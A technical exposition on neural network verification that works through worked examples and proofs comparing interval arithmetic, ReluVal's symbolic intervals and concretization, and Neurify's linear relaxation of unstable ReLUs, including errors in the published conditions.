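The size of such a box can be calculated. Take a centre point m and let every input vary by at most ε. Running the network once at m shows which ReLUs are on and which are off, and with these states fixed, every neuron's input is a linear expression. If a neuron's input has the value v at m and the coefficients a₁, …, a_d, then its range over the box is

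v ± ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|)

The sign cannot change as long as ε ≤ |v| / (|a₁| + … + |a_d|). If ε is no larger than the smallest of these ratios in the network, every ReLU is stable and the output range is exact.

In the one-input example, the inputs to the two ReLUs are x and x + 1, which equal 1 and 2 at the centre x = 1. Both have coefficient 1, so the ratios are also 1 and 2. On the box [0, 2], where ε = 1, both ReLUs are on, and the output expression x − (x + 1) = −1 is exact. The original box [−1, 3] has the same centre, but its ε is 2, which exceeds the first ratio, so ReLU(x) is unstable there.

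Plain interval arithmetic does not become exact on small boxes. Around the same centre it computes

[1 − ε, 1 + ε] − [2 − ε, 2 + ε] = [−1 − 2ε, −1 + 2ε]

so it encloses a constant output in an interval of width 4ε for every ε up to 1. The interval shrinks with the box, but it is never exact while the box has any width. On the vanishingly small boxes where the CIFAR-10 network's plain intervals were roughly a thousand times too wide, symbolic intervals would have been exact.

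A large network may need a very small box to make every ReLU stable, because the neuron with the smallest ratio limits the size of the box. The MNIST network on which Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal has 1,024 ReLUs, and the limit is tiny if even one of them is close to switching at the chosen image. Shrinking the box does not help if it must contain points on both sides of a switch. In the one-input example, ReLU(x) is unstable on every box with 0 in its interior, however narrow.

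## What ReluVal does at an unstable ReLU

No linear expression is exact at an unstable ReLU, so ReluVal replaces expressions with numbers, a step Wang and colleagues call concretization. Their example is ReLU(6x + 1). If x ranges over [0, 1], then 6x + 1 is at least 1, so ReluVal passes the expression on unchanged. If x ranges over [−1, 1], then 6x + 1 runs from −5 to 7, and the bounds after the ReLU are the numbers 0 and 7. These bounds no longer depend on x, even though the ReLU is on for every x above −1/6, more than half of the interval.

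### The rule

Let L be the minimum of Eq_low over the input box and U the maximum of Eq_up. ReluVal treats a ReLU as unstable when L < 0 < U. Algorithm 1, the pseudocode for ReluVal's forward pass, then changes the two expressions as follows:

- Eq_low becomes 0.
- Eq_up stays as it is if its minimum over the box is positive. Otherwise it becomes the number U.

The same branch also marks the ReLU as undecided, which helps ReluVal choose where to cut the input box later.

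The new lower bound is valid because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. For the upper bound, let ẑ(x) be the ReLU's input. Since ẑ(x) ≤ Eq_up(x),

ReLU(ẑ(x)) = max(0, ẑ(x)) ≤ max(0, Eq_up(x))

If Eq_up is positive throughout the box, the upper bound max(0, Eq_up) equals Eq_up, and ReluVal can keep the expression. If Eq_up is negative somewhere in the box, max(0, Eq_up) is not linear, so ReluVal uses its largest value, U, instead.

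ReluVal can keep the upper expression at an unstable ReLU only if it differs from the lower one, which requires an unstable ReLU in an earlier layer. If the two are identical, the upper expression takes the same negative values as the lower one, and ReluVal replaces both with numbers.

### Minimum or maximum

In the text accompanying the algorithm, Wang and colleagues write that ReluVal evaluates the upper equation over the box and passes the equation on if the value is greater than 0. A reader could easily mistake this value for the equation's maximum.

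The unstable branch of Algorithm 1 cannot be testing the maximum of the upper expression, because the first branch already handles every neuron where that maximum is at most 0. A second test of the maximum would never succeed, and the line that replaces the expression with a number would never run. Liu and colleagues test the minimum explicitly in their reimplementation. They also keep the expression when its minimum is exactly 0, whereas Algorithm 1 replaces it. Both choices are sound, but keeping the expression gives slightly tighter bounds.

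A program that tested the maximum could certify false properties. On [−1, 3], the maximum of x is 3, so the program would keep x as the upper bound on ReLU(x). But at x = −1 this bound is −1, while ReLU(−1) is 0. In the one-input example f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x+1), the program would compute the upper expression

x − (x + 1) = −1

and report that the output never exceeds −1. The true output at x = −1 is 0. The program would therefore "prove" that f(x) stays below −1/2, which is false.

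### The one-input example

With the correct rule, the first ReLU receives x, whose minimum is −1 and whose maximum is 3. ReluVal replaces both of its expressions, and the bounds on ReLU(x) become 0 and 3. The second ReLU receives x + 1, which is never negative on the box, so both of its expressions remain x + 1. The output expressions are

Eq_up = 3 − (x + 1) = 2 − x

Eq_low = 0 − (x + 1) = −x − 1

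The upper expression has a maximum of 3 at x = −1, and the lower one has a minimum of −4 at x = 3. ReluVal's output range is therefore [−4, 3], the same as under plain interval arithmetic, although the true range is [−1, 0].

The expressions are still more informative than the two numbers. At any given x they are only 3 apart, and at x = 3 the upper expression gives the exact output, −1. But the output range runs from the lower expression's minimum to the upper expression's maximum, which can occur at different values of x. Only one of the two hidden neurons still has an expression in x, so its x term cannot cancel.

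This calculation depends on how the stability test treats a minimum of exactly 0, which is the minimum of x + 1 on the box. Algorithm 1 counts a ReLU as on if the minimum is at least 0, but the accompanying text requires it to be greater than 0. Under the stricter test, ReluVal would also replace x + 1 with the numbers 0 and 4. The output range would be the same here, but later layers would have no expressions to work with.

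### Subtraction after concretization

The loss is most severe when a network subtracts two nearly equal values. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, studied this problem because they wanted to bound the difference between two similar networks, such as a network and a compressed copy of it. One of their examples uses the functions 2.1x and 2x on [−1, 1]. Symbolic intervals give the difference exactly, as 0.1x, with the range [−0.1, 0.1]. If each function then passes through a ReLU, both ReLUs are unstable, and concretization gives

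[0, 2.1] − [0, 2] = [−2, 2.1]

Adding the ReLUs halves the width of the difference's true range, which is now [0, 0.1], but the computed range is about 20 times as wide as before.

The same happens inside a small network with two inputs, x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5]. One of its first hidden neurons computes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ before its ReLU. In a compressed copy with weights rounded to whole numbers, the corresponding neuron computes 2x₁ − 2x₂. The two values differ by 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which is at most 1.1, and the ReLUs cannot increase this difference. But each ReLU's input can be positive or negative, so ReluVal encloses the first neuron's output in [0, 9.3] and the second's in [0, 10]. Based on these intervals alone, the difference could be anything from −9.3 to 10. Paulsen and colleagues report that ReluVal computes an interval about 40 wide for the difference between the two networks' outputs.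 Their own method, which carries the differences between matching neurons forward directly, computes one about 7 wide in a single pass.

ReluVal was also tested on a network that computes f(x) − f(x) from two identical copies of f. The output is always 0, but ReluVal timed out after several hours without proving that the output stays close to 0. If a first-layer ReLU is unstable, it has the bounds 0 and U in both copies. After concretization, ReluVal has no record that the two neurons always have the same value, so subtracting one from the other gives [−U, U].

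### How one unstable ReLU leads to others

Concretization also affects how ReluVal classifies later neurons. Suppose the one-input network has a second hidden layer, with a neuron that computes

z = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x) + 1

before its ReLU. For x below 0, z equals x + 2, which rises from 1 towards 2. For x at or above 0, it equals 2. The true range of z is therefore [1, 2], and its ReLU is on throughout the box.

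ReluVal has the expression x + 1 for the first term but only the numbers 0 and 3 for ReLU(x). It computes

Eq_low = (x + 1) − 3 + 1 = x − 1

Eq_up = (x + 1) − 0 + 1 = x + 2

The lower bound x − 1 has a minimum of −2 and the upper bound x + 2 has a maximum of 5, so ReluVal treats the ReLU as unstable, although z never comes near 0. ReluVal keeps x + 2 as the upper bound because it is at least 1 on the box, and replaces the lower bound with 0.

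This second replacement discards correct information. At x = 3, the lower expression x − 1 equals 2, which is the exact value of z there, but the new lower bound is 0. A third layer shows the consequences. Let the second layer also contain a neuron w = ReLU(x+1), which is never negative and so passes through its own ReLU unchanged. Let a neuron in the third layer compute

v = ReLU(z) − ReLU(w) + 3

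Its true range is [1, 4]. ReluVal obtains

Eq_low = 0 − (x + 1) + 3 = 2 − x

Eq_up = (x + 2) − (x + 1) + 3 = 4

| Value before the ReLU | True range | Plain intervals | ReluVal's expressions | ReluVal's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | [−1, 3] | [−1, 3] | x | [−1, 3] |
| x + 1 | [0, 4] | [0, 4] | x + 1 | [0, 4] |
| z | [1, 2] | [−2, 5] | x − 1 and x + 2 | [−2, 5] |
| w | [0, 4] | [0, 4] | x + 1 | [0, 4] |
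| v | [1, 4] | [−1, 8] | 2 − x and 4 | [−1, 4] |

Because ReluVal kept the upper expression for z, its x cancels and the upper bound on v is exact, whereas plain interval arithmetic gives 8. But the lower bound is −1, so ReluVal also treats the ReLU that receives v as unstable. If ReluVal had kept x − 1 as the lower bound on ReLU(z), the lower bound on v would have been (x − 1) − (x + 1) + 3 = 1, which is the true minimum. ReluVal counts three of the network's five ReLUs as unstable, but only one changes state on the box.

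The rule for the upper expression can also make a bound worse when a neuron's value goes down. Suppose the constant in z is −0.5 instead of 1, which lowers z by 1.5 at every input. The upper expression becomes x + 0.5, which is negative at x = −1, so ReluVal replaces it with its maximum, 3.5. The upper expression for v is then

3.5 − (x + 1) + 3 = 5.5 − x

with a maximum of 6.5. The true maximum of v has fallen from 4 to 3, but ReluVal's upper bound has risen from 4 to 6.5. A small change in a weight or in the input box can have a similar effect if it pushes the minimum of an upper expression past 0.

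The effect of these losses depends on how many neurons ReluVal has to concretize. Wang and colleagues found only one or two such neurons in the second layer when the input box was small, but each can still affect every neuron in later layers.

### Why ReluVal is never looser than plain intervals

In the one-input example, ReluVal did no better than plain interval arithmetic. It can never do worse. If f(X) is the true range of an output over the input box X, and F(X) is the range from plain interval arithmetic, then

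f(X) ⊆ [min Eq_low, max Eq_up] ⊆ F(X)

Wang and colleagues argue informally that plain interval arithmetic is the extreme case of their method in which the program keeps no expressions. An induction over the layers gives a full proof, assuming exact arithmetic.

The first inclusion follows if Eq_low(x) ≤ z(x) ≤ Eq_up(x) for every neuron and every x in the box. These bounds hold at the inputs because both expressions equal the input variable. The rules for weighted sums and stable ReLUs preserve the bounds from one layer to the next, and the inequality for max(0, Eq_up(x)) shows that unstable ReLUs do too. The bounds therefore hold at the output, so f(X) lies between the minimum of Eq_low and the maximum of Eq_up.

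The second inclusion needs a comparison with the plain limits. Let l and u be the limits that plain interval arithmetic computes for a neuron. The claim is that

l ≤ Eq_low(x) and Eq_up(x) ≤ u

for every x in the box. For an input variable, l and u are the limits of the box, so the claim is true. Now suppose it is true for all values zⱼ in one layer, with expressions Eq_low,ⱼ and Eq_up,ⱼ and plain limits lⱼ and uⱼ. A neuron in the next layer with weights wⱼ and bias b has the upper expression

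Eq_up′(x) = b + Σ wⱼ Eq_up,ⱼ(x) (over positive weights) + Σ wⱼ Eq_low,ⱼ(x) (over negative weights)

Replacing each Eq_up,ⱼ(x) with uⱼ and each Eq_low,ⱼ(x) with lⱼ never decreases this sum, because lowering a value with a negative weight raises the total. The result is the upper limit from plain interval arithmetic. The same argument with the signs reversed works for the lower expression.

We still have to check the ReLU. Before the ReLU, the claim gives l ≤ L and U ≤ u, where L is again the minimum of Eq_low and U is the maximum of Eq_up. The ReLU then changes the plain limits to max(0, l) and max(0, u).

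- If the ReLU is off, then U ≤ 0 and ReluVal sets both expressions to 0. Since l ≤ L ≤ U ≤ 0, the plain lower limit is also 0, and the plain upper limit is at least 0.
- If the ReLU is on, then L ≥ 0 and the expressions do not change. Both l and 0 are at most L, so max(0, l) ≤ L. On the upper side, U ≤ u ≤ max(0, u).
- If the ReLU is unstable, then l ≤ L < 0, so the plain lower limit is 0, the same as ReluVal's. The upper expression either stays the same or becomes the constant U. Its maximum is U in both cases, and U ≤ u.

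The claim therefore holds for every layer up to the output, so ReluVal recognises every ReLU that plain interval arithmetic can show to be stable.

Setting the lower bound to 0 is essential to this guarantee, but it is not the only sound choice. Since ReLU(t) ≥ t for every t, ReluVal could also have kept Eq_low unchanged at an unstable ReLU. In the one-input example, the lower expression for the output would then be x − (x + 1) = −1, which is the exact minimum, instead of the −4 that ReluVal computes. But the lower bound on ReLU(x) itself would be x, which falls to −1 on the box, so a network that outputs ReLU(x) would get a looser range than plain interval arithmetic gives, with its lower bound of 0. Neurify has the same risk, since its sloped lower bound can also fall below 0.

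## How Neurify bounds an unstable ReLU with two sloped lines

When ReluVal replaces an expression with numbers at an unstable ReLU, the input terms in that expression can no longer cancel in later layers. Neurify instead encloses the ReLU between two sloped lines, so both of the neuron's bounds remain linear expressions in the inputs. This technique, which Wang and colleagues call symbolic linear relaxation, combines ReluVal's symbolic intervals with the triangle of linear constraints that Ehlers used in Planet.

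### The triangle around a ReLU

Let ẑ be a ReLU's input and h its output, and suppose that ẑ lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Planet relates ẑ and h by three inequalities:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ ẑ

h ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l)

The first two hold because a ReLU returns the larger of 0 and its input. The third uses the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), the two ends of the ReLU's graph on this interval, as an upper bound. The graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u), so it never goes above that line. Together, the inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at these three points. All three lie on the graph, so any convex region that contains the graph also contains the triangle.

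For ReLU(x) on [−1, 3], the third inequality is h ≤ 0.75(x + 1). The output of the one-input example is h − (x + 1), and a linear-programming solver can find its minimum and maximum over the triangle. Since h ≥ x, the output is at least x − (x + 1) = −1. Since h ≤ 0.75(x + 1), the output is at most −0.25(x + 1), which is largest at x = −1, where it equals 0. The solver finds the true range, [−1, 0].

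The size of the triangle depends on l and u. Planet first computes them with plain interval arithmetic, which Wang and colleagues criticise as too loose, but then tightens them by solving two linear programs for each neuron to find its smallest and largest values. The tighter limits give smaller triangles, and Planet can repeat the process, but each round needs many calls to the solver. Neurify takes l and u from symbolic intervals, which need no solver when the input set is a box.

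### One line below and one above

A symbolic interval holds only one lower and one upper expression, but the triangle has two lower sides. Neurify therefore keeps the upper side and replaces the two lower ones with a single line through (0, 0).

The simplest case is a neuron whose lower and upper expressions are the same, as they always are in the first layer with an unstable ReLU. Call this expression Eq, and let l and u be its concrete bounds. Neurify uses

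u/(u − l) · Eq ≤ ReLU(Eq) ≤ u/(u − l) · (Eq − l)

Both lines have slope u/(u − l), so they are parallel. The vertical gap between them is −ul/(u − l), which is positive because l is negative.

For ReLU(x) on [−1, 3], the slope is 3/4 and the gap is also 3/4:

0.75x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.75x + 0.75

| x | Lower line | ReLU(x) | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |

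The upper line is exact at both ends of the interval, and the lower line is exact at 0.

On this interval, ReluVal's constant bounds, 0 and 3, enclose a rectangle with an area of 12. Neurify's lines enclose a parallelogram with an area of 3, and the triangle has an area of 1.5. The parallelogram always has twice the area of the triangle, because its area is −ul and the triangle's is −ul/2.

The gap between the two lines is always smaller than both u and −l, so a ReLU whose input range only just crosses 0 causes little error. If the range is [−0.01, 3], Neurify's lines are less than 0.01 apart, whereas ReluVal uses the constant bounds 0 and 3. As l approaches 0 from below, both of Neurify's lines approach Eq, the exact result for a ReLU that is always on. As u approaches 0 from above, both approach 0, the exact result for a ReLU that is always off.

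### Why the slope is u/(u − l)

Suppose the lower line passes through (0, 0) and has slope k. It stays below the ReLU if k is between 0 and 1. Its error is 0 at the origin and grows in both directions, so the largest error occurs at one end of the interval:

- At ẑ = l, the ReLU is 0 and the line is at kl, so the error is −kl.
- At ẑ = u, the ReLU is u and the line is at ku, so the error is (1 − k)u.

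A steeper line has a larger error at l and a smaller one at u. The larger of the two errors is as small as possible when they are equal:

−kl = (1 − k)u

k = u/(u − l)

On [−1, 3], the errors are k and 3(1 − k). Both are 0.75 when k = 0.75.

In the appendix to the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues prove that no other line would give a smaller largest error, even if it did not pass through the origin. Their Lemma A.1 first establishes that the largest error of each of Neurify's lines is

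m = −ul/(u − l)

The lower line reaches this error at both ends of the interval, and the upper line reaches it at ẑ = 0. ReluVal's constant upper bound of u has an error of u wherever the ReLU outputs 0.

Property A.3 then rules out anything better. For the lower bound, take any line with an error of m₁ at l and m₂ at u. It passes through (l, −m₁) and (u, u − m₂), so its value at 0 is

−(ul + um₁ − lm₂)/(u − l)

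A valid lower line cannot be positive there, because ReLU(0) = 0. The expression in the first pair of brackets must therefore be at least 0, which means

um₁ + (−l)m₂ ≥ −ul

If m₁ and m₂ were both smaller than m, the left side would be smaller than (u − l)m, which equals −ul. This is a contradiction, so at least one of the two errors is m or more.

For the upper bound, suppose a line kẑ + m′ has a largest error below m. Its error at 0 is m′, so m′ < m. The line must also lie on or above the ReLU at both ends:

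ku + m′ ≥ u

kl + m′ ≥ 0

The first condition gives k ≥ (u − m′)/u, and the second gives k ≤ −m′/l. Both can hold only if m′ ≥ −ul/(u − l) = m, which again is a contradiction. (The paper omits m′ from the second condition but derives the correct limit on k.)

The upper line is also optimal in a stronger sense, because no linear expression in ẑ gives a lower valid upper bound at any point of the interval. Any valid upper line must be at least 0 at ẑ = l and at least u at ẑ = u, so it lies on or above Neurify's line at both ends and therefore everywhere in between.

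No lower line has the same advantage. The flat line at 0 is exact only when the ReLU is off, and the line h = ẑ is exact only when it is on. Neurify's lower line is a compromise between the two.

### The one-input example

In the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x+1), the first ReLU is unstable and lies between 0.75x and 0.75x + 0.75. The second is always on and passes x + 1 to the output neuron. The rule for weighted sums gives

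Eq_up = (0.75x + 0.75) − (x + 1) = −0.25x − 0.25

Eq_low = 0.75x − (x + 1) = −0.25x − 1

The upper expression has a maximum of 0 at x = −1, and the lower one has a minimum of −1.75 at x = 3, so Neurify's output range is [−1.75, 0]. The true range is [−1, 0], and plain interval arithmetic and ReluVal both gave [−4, 3]. Neurify can therefore prove, for example, that the output is never positive, which a single pass of ReluVal cannot do.

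After the ReLU, the first hidden neuron's expression keeps three quarters of its x term, and that part cancels against the x term from the second neuron. On their conference poster, Wang and colleagues label ReluVal's rule "dependencies ignored" and Neurify's "partial dependencies".

The improvement continues in deeper layers. The neuron z = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x) + 1 now has the bounds

Eq_low = (x + 1) − (0.75x + 0.75) + 1 = 0.25x + 1.25

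Eq_up = (x + 1) − 0.75x + 1 = 0.25x + 2

The lower expression is never less than 1, so Neurify recognises that the ReLU is always on and passes both expressions through unchanged.

The neuron w = ReLU(x+1) still has the exact expression x + 1. For the neuron v = ReLU(z) − ReLU(w) + 3 in the third layer, Neurify therefore obtains

Eq_low = (0.25x + 1.25) − (x + 1) + 3 = 3.25 − 0.75x

Eq_up = (0.25x + 2) − (x + 1) + 3 = 4 − 0.75x

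| Value | True range | ReluVal | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | [−1, 0] | [−4, 3] | [−1.75, 0] |
| z | [1, 2] | [−2, 5] | [1, 2.75] |
| v | [1, 4] | [−1, 4] | [1, 4.75] |

Neurify counts only one of this network's five ReLUs as unstable, the one that actually switches, while ReluVal counted three. However, Neurify's upper bound on v is looser than ReluVal's because a sloped lower bound can fall below 0.

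### Cancellation between similar neurons

Neurify also does better than ReluVal when a network subtracts two similar neurons, such as the pair in the *ReluDiff* example, whose ReLUs receive 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ and 2x₁ − 2x₂. With x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5], these inputs range over [−2.9, 9.3] and [−2, 10], so Neurify's slopes are 9.3/12.2, or about 0.762, and 10/12, or about 0.833. Subtracting the first neuron's bounds from the second's gives

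Eq_up ≈ 0.218x₁ − 0.066x₂ + 1.667

Eq_low ≈ 0.218x₁ − 0.066x₂ − 2.211

Most of each input's contribution has cancelled, and Neurify computes a range of about [−1.67, 2.91]. This is less than a quarter as wide as ReluVal's range of [−9.3, 10], but still about four times as wide as the true range of [0, 1.1].

Even two identical neurons do not cancel completely. If a network subtracts one copy of ReLU(x) from another on [−1, 3], the result is always 0. Neurify computes

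Eq_up = (0.75x + 0.75) − 0.75x = 0.75

Eq_low = 0.75x − (0.75x + 0.75) = −0.75

The x terms cancel but the gap remains, because the two expressions do not encode that both copies have the same error at any given x. ReluVal's range would be [−3, 3].

### The best slope for the output

Wang and colleagues describe their relaxation as the tightest achievable because it minimizes the largest error. Their proof covers only the error at a single ReLU. The resulting bounds on the network's output are not always the tightest, as the one-input example shows.

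Suppose the lower bound on ReLU(x) is kx, with any k from 0 to 1. The lower expression for f(x) is then kx − (x + 1), which has a minimum of 3k − 4 at x = 3, so k = 1 gives the tightest bound. But if another network outputs ReLU(x) by itself, the lower bound on its output is −k, and k = 0 is best.

| Slope k of the lower line | Largest error at the ReLU | Lower bound on f(x) | Lower bound on ReLU(x) |
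|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | −1.75 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| True minimum | – | −1 | 0 |

Neurify's slope minimizes the error at the ReLU but does not give the best output bound for either network. The best slope depends on the weights in later layers, so a program cannot compute it from the ReLU's own input alone. If a neuron's value reaches the output along several paths, the best slope may also differ between the output's lower and upper bounds.

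Keeping the error small at each neuron is still worthwhile because the gaps between lower and upper expressions never cancel in later weighted sums. Wang and colleagues argue that reducing errors in early layers therefore reduces the output error considerably. But this does not mean that the balanced slope is optimal for every network.

### When Neurify is looser than plain intervals

For a network that computes ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 3], plain interval arithmetic and ReluVal both give the exact output range, [0, 3], while Neurify gives [−0.75, 3]. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that Neurify's enclosure is not always contained in ReluVal's, because its lower bound can be negative even though a ReLU's output cannot.

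Only Neurify's lower line can be looser than the bound ReluVal would use. The upper line never rises above u, which is ReluVal's upper bound. The lower line is above ReluVal's lower bound of 0 where the ReLU's input ẑ is positive, but below it where ẑ is negative. It is lowest at ẑ = l, where its distance below 0 equals the vertical distance between the two lines.

A negative lower bound can make Neurify treat a stable ReLU in a later layer as unstable. Suppose a neuron in the next layer applies its ReLU to ReLU(x) + 0.5. Plain interval arithmetic bounds this input to [0.5, 3.5], so the ReLU is always on. Neurify's lower expression for the input is 0.75x + 0.5, which falls to −0.25 at x = −1, so Neurify treats the ReLU as unstable and relaxes it too. ReluVal identifies every stable ReLU that plain interval arithmetic does, but Neurify has no such guarantee.

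A negative weight turns a loose lower bound into a loose upper bound. This is why the upper bound on v is 4 under ReluVal but 4.75 under Neurify. The neuron z subtracts ReLU(x), and Neurify's lower line allows ReLU(x) to be −0.75 at x = −1. That raises the upper bound on z by 0.75 at this point, and the error carries over to v.

A program could avoid these losses in the concrete bounds by computing both kinds of range for each neuron. Since both are valid, it could keep the larger lower limit and the smaller upper limit. For ReLU(x) + 0.5, this would give [0.5, 3.5] and show that the ReLU is stable. Even without this combination, Neurify's bounds were tighter than ReluVal's on average on the networks that Wang and colleagues measured.

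### Neurons with two different expressions

After the first unstable ReLU, a neuron's lower and upper expressions may differ. Let l_low and u_low be the minimum and maximum of Eq_low over the input box, and l_up and u_up those of Eq_up. The neuron's input ẑ lies between the two expressions. Since a ReLU never decreases as its input grows,

ReLU(Eq_low) ≤ ReLU(ẑ) ≤ ReLU(Eq_up)

at every point of the box. It is therefore enough to find a linear lower bound on ReLU(Eq_low) and a linear upper bound on ReLU(Eq_up). Neurify's paper uses a separate slope for each:

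lower: u_low/(u_low − l_low) · Eq_low

upper: u_up/(u_up − l_up) · (Eq_up − l_up)

Each formula applies only if its own expression takes both signs. If Eq_low is never positive, ReLU(Eq_low) is 0, so the new lower bound is 0. If Eq_up is never negative, ReLU(Eq_up) equals Eq_up, so the upper expression stays the same. For an unstable ReLU, l_low is negative and u_up is positive, which leaves four cases:

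| Eq_low | Eq_up | New lower expression | New upper expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never positive (u_low ≤ 0) | Takes both signs (l_up < 0) | 0 | u_up/(u_up − l_up) · (Eq_up − l_up) |
| Never positive (u_low ≤ 0) | Never negative (l_up ≥ 0) | 0 | Eq_up |
| Takes both signs (u_low > 0) | Takes both signs (l_up < 0) | u_low/(u_low − l_low) · Eq_low | u_up/(u_up − l_up) · (Eq_up − l_up) |
| Takes both signs (u_low > 0) | Never negative (l_up ≥ 0) | u_low/(u_low − l_low) · Eq_low | Eq_up |

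In the second case, Neurify does the same as ReluVal. In the other cases, at least one of the new expressions is a sloped line where ReluVal would use a constant.

The error formula −ul/(u − l) still applies to each expression, with that expression's own bounds. For a deeper neuron, however, it measures the distance from ReLU(Eq_low) or ReLU(Eq_up), which may differ from the neuron's actual output, so it does not include any looseness from earlier layers.

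Changing the constant in z from 1 to −0.5 gives an example of the last case. The bounds become

Eq_low = 0.25x − 0.25, with range [−0.5, 0.5]

Eq_up = 0.25x + 0.5, with range [0.25, 1.25]

The lower slope is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so the new lower expression is 0.125x − 0.125. The upper expression stays at 0.25x + 0.5. Applying the sloped formula to the upper expression as well would be a mistake. It would give

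1.25/(1.25 − 0.25) · (0.25x + 0.5 − 0.25) = 0.3125x + 0.3125

At x = 0, this "upper bound" is 0.3125, although ReLU(z) is 0.5 there.

With the correct expressions, the bounds on v are

Eq_low = (0.125x − 0.125) − (x + 1) + 3 = 1.875 − 0.875x

Eq_up = (0.25x + 0.5) − (x + 1) + 3 = 2.5 − 0.75x

and the computed range is [−0.75, 3.25]. The true range is [−0.5, 3], and ReluVal gives [−1, 6.5]. Lowering z made ReluVal's upper bound on v jump from 4 to 6.5, but Neurify's falls from 4.75 to 3.25. Neurify's rule has no such jump, since the sloped upper line approaches Eq_up as l_up approaches 0 from below.

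The four cases are harder to recover from the paper because the conditions printed in its Equation 8 contain an error. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues give the second and fourth cases identical conditions but different results. The printed condition for the third case requires Eq_low never to be positive and Eq_up always to be positive, but the formulas for that case apply when each expression can be either positive or negative. The sentence after the equation describes the third case correctly.

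Following the printed conditions literally would make the method unsound. For ReLU(x) on [−1, 3], the lower and upper expressions both equal x and take both signs, which matches the conditions printed for the second and fourth cases. Both cases keep x as the upper bound, but at x = −1 that bound is −1, which is below the ReLU's output of 0. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the lower and upper expressions separate rules, each depending only on that expression's own range. The Columbia group's released program uses neither version and scales both expressions by the same slope.

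## Separate or parallel bounds, and dependencies on hidden neurons

In Neurify's released program, a neuron's lower and upper expressions are parallel, meaning they have the same coefficients and differ only in their constants. Brix and Noll (2020) describe this design in *Debona*. They rewrote part of Neurify, partly to remove errors that in rare cases produced wrong verdicts. Henriksen and Lomuscio describe the same design in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, referring to what they call the latest version of Neurify. An earlier version, perhaps the one used for the 2018 measurements, may have worked differently.

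### One linear part and two constants

In the program, the two expressions for a neuron have the form

Eq_low(x) = g(x) + δ_low

Eq_up(x) = g(x) + δ_up

where g is linear in the network's inputs and the two δs are numbers. Weighted sums preserve this form. A weight w turns the linear part into w·g whether the sum uses the lower or the upper expression, so only the constants depend on the sign of w. Stable ReLUs preserve it too.

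Unstable ReLUs are the difficulty. After the first layer that contains one, the separate slopes in Neurify's paper usually differ, and the new expressions are no longer parallel. The program uses a single slope instead:

s = u_up/(u_up − l_low)

lower: s · Eq_low

upper: s · (Eq_up − l_low)

These bounds are sound. The ReLU's input ẑ always lies between l_low and u_up, so the two-line enclosure on that interval gives

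sẑ ≤ ReLU(ẑ) ≤ s(ẑ − l_low)

Since s is positive, replacing ẑ with Eq_low on the left and with Eq_up on the right can only loosen the bounds.

Wang and colleagues write out this shared slope in their appendix but reject it because separate slopes give a smaller maximum error.

### What the shared slope costs at one neuron

The difference first appears in the second layer with an unstable ReLU. Let a = ReLU(x) be the first hidden neuron of the one-input example, with x in [−1, 3]. Both rules enclose a between 0.75x and 0.75x + 0.75, because its ReLU receives a single exact expression. Now let a neuron in the next layer compute h = ReLU(a − 1). Its input has the bounds

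Eq_low = 0.75x − 1, with range [−1.75, 1.25]

Eq_up = 0.75x − 0.25, with range [−1, 2]

The separate slopes are 1.25/3 ≈ 0.417 for the lower expression and 2/3 for the upper one. The shared slope is 2/3.75 ≈ 0.533.

| Rule | Lower expression for h | Upper expression for h | Computed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 0.3125x − 0.417 | 0.5x + 0.5 | [−0.73, 2] |
| Shared slope | 0.4x − 0.533 | 0.4x + 0.8 | [−0.93, 2] |

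The true range of h is [0, 2]. Under the error measure Wang and colleagues use, sharing the slope raises the largest error from about 0.73 to 0.93.

Separate slopes give a lower, tighter upper expression at every x below 3, where the two upper expressions meet. But the shared rule gives a higher, tighter lower expression for x above 4/3. At x = 3, its lower expression is 0.67, compared with 0.52 for separate slopes.

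### Two paths from one hidden neuron

Symbolic intervals can cancel terms in the network's inputs, but not the uncertainty about a hidden neuron. Suppose two neurons in the second layer both compute a + 1. Their lower expression, 0.75x + 1, is at least 0.25, so both ReLUs are on. If the output neuron subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but propagating lower and upper expressions separately gives [−0.75, 0.75], the same range as for two copies of ReLU(x). The upper bound comes from placing a on its upper line along one path and on its lower line along the other. This is the dependency problem again, with a hidden neuron in place of an input. Kern and colleagues show the same effect in a larger example, where one neuron's upper bound uses both the upper and the lower line of a neuron several layers earlier.

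The loss also occurs when the two contributions only partly cancel. Brix and Noll consider a value f₁ with bounds l₁ ≤ f₁ ≤ u₁, and a network that computes f₁ − ½f₁ along two paths. Bounding each path first gives an upper bound of u₁ − ½l₁, whereas combining the paths first gives ½u₁. With a in place of f₁, the gap between the lower and upper expressions is 1.125 if each path is bounded first and 0.375 if the paths are combined first.

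Brix and Noll report that Neurify's program combines the paths first, although its paper does not describe this step. The parallel bounds make it easy.

### Tracking each error separately

With parallel lines, a program can describe an unstable ReLU by an equation. If the ReLU's input ẑ lies in [l, u] and s = u/(u − l), then

ReLU(ẑ) = sẑ + e, with 0 ≤ e ≤ −sl

The error e depends on the input, but its limits are fixed numbers. The program can therefore treat e as one more variable and carry its coefficient forward. For the neuron a, the equation is

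a = 0.75x + e, with 0 ≤ e ≤ 0.75

so (a + 1) − (a + 1) becomes (0.75x + e + 1) − (0.75x + e + 1), which is exactly 0. Lines with different slopes do not allow this. The gap between 0.3125x − 0.417 and 0.5x + 0.5 changes with x, so no error term with fixed limits describes it exactly.

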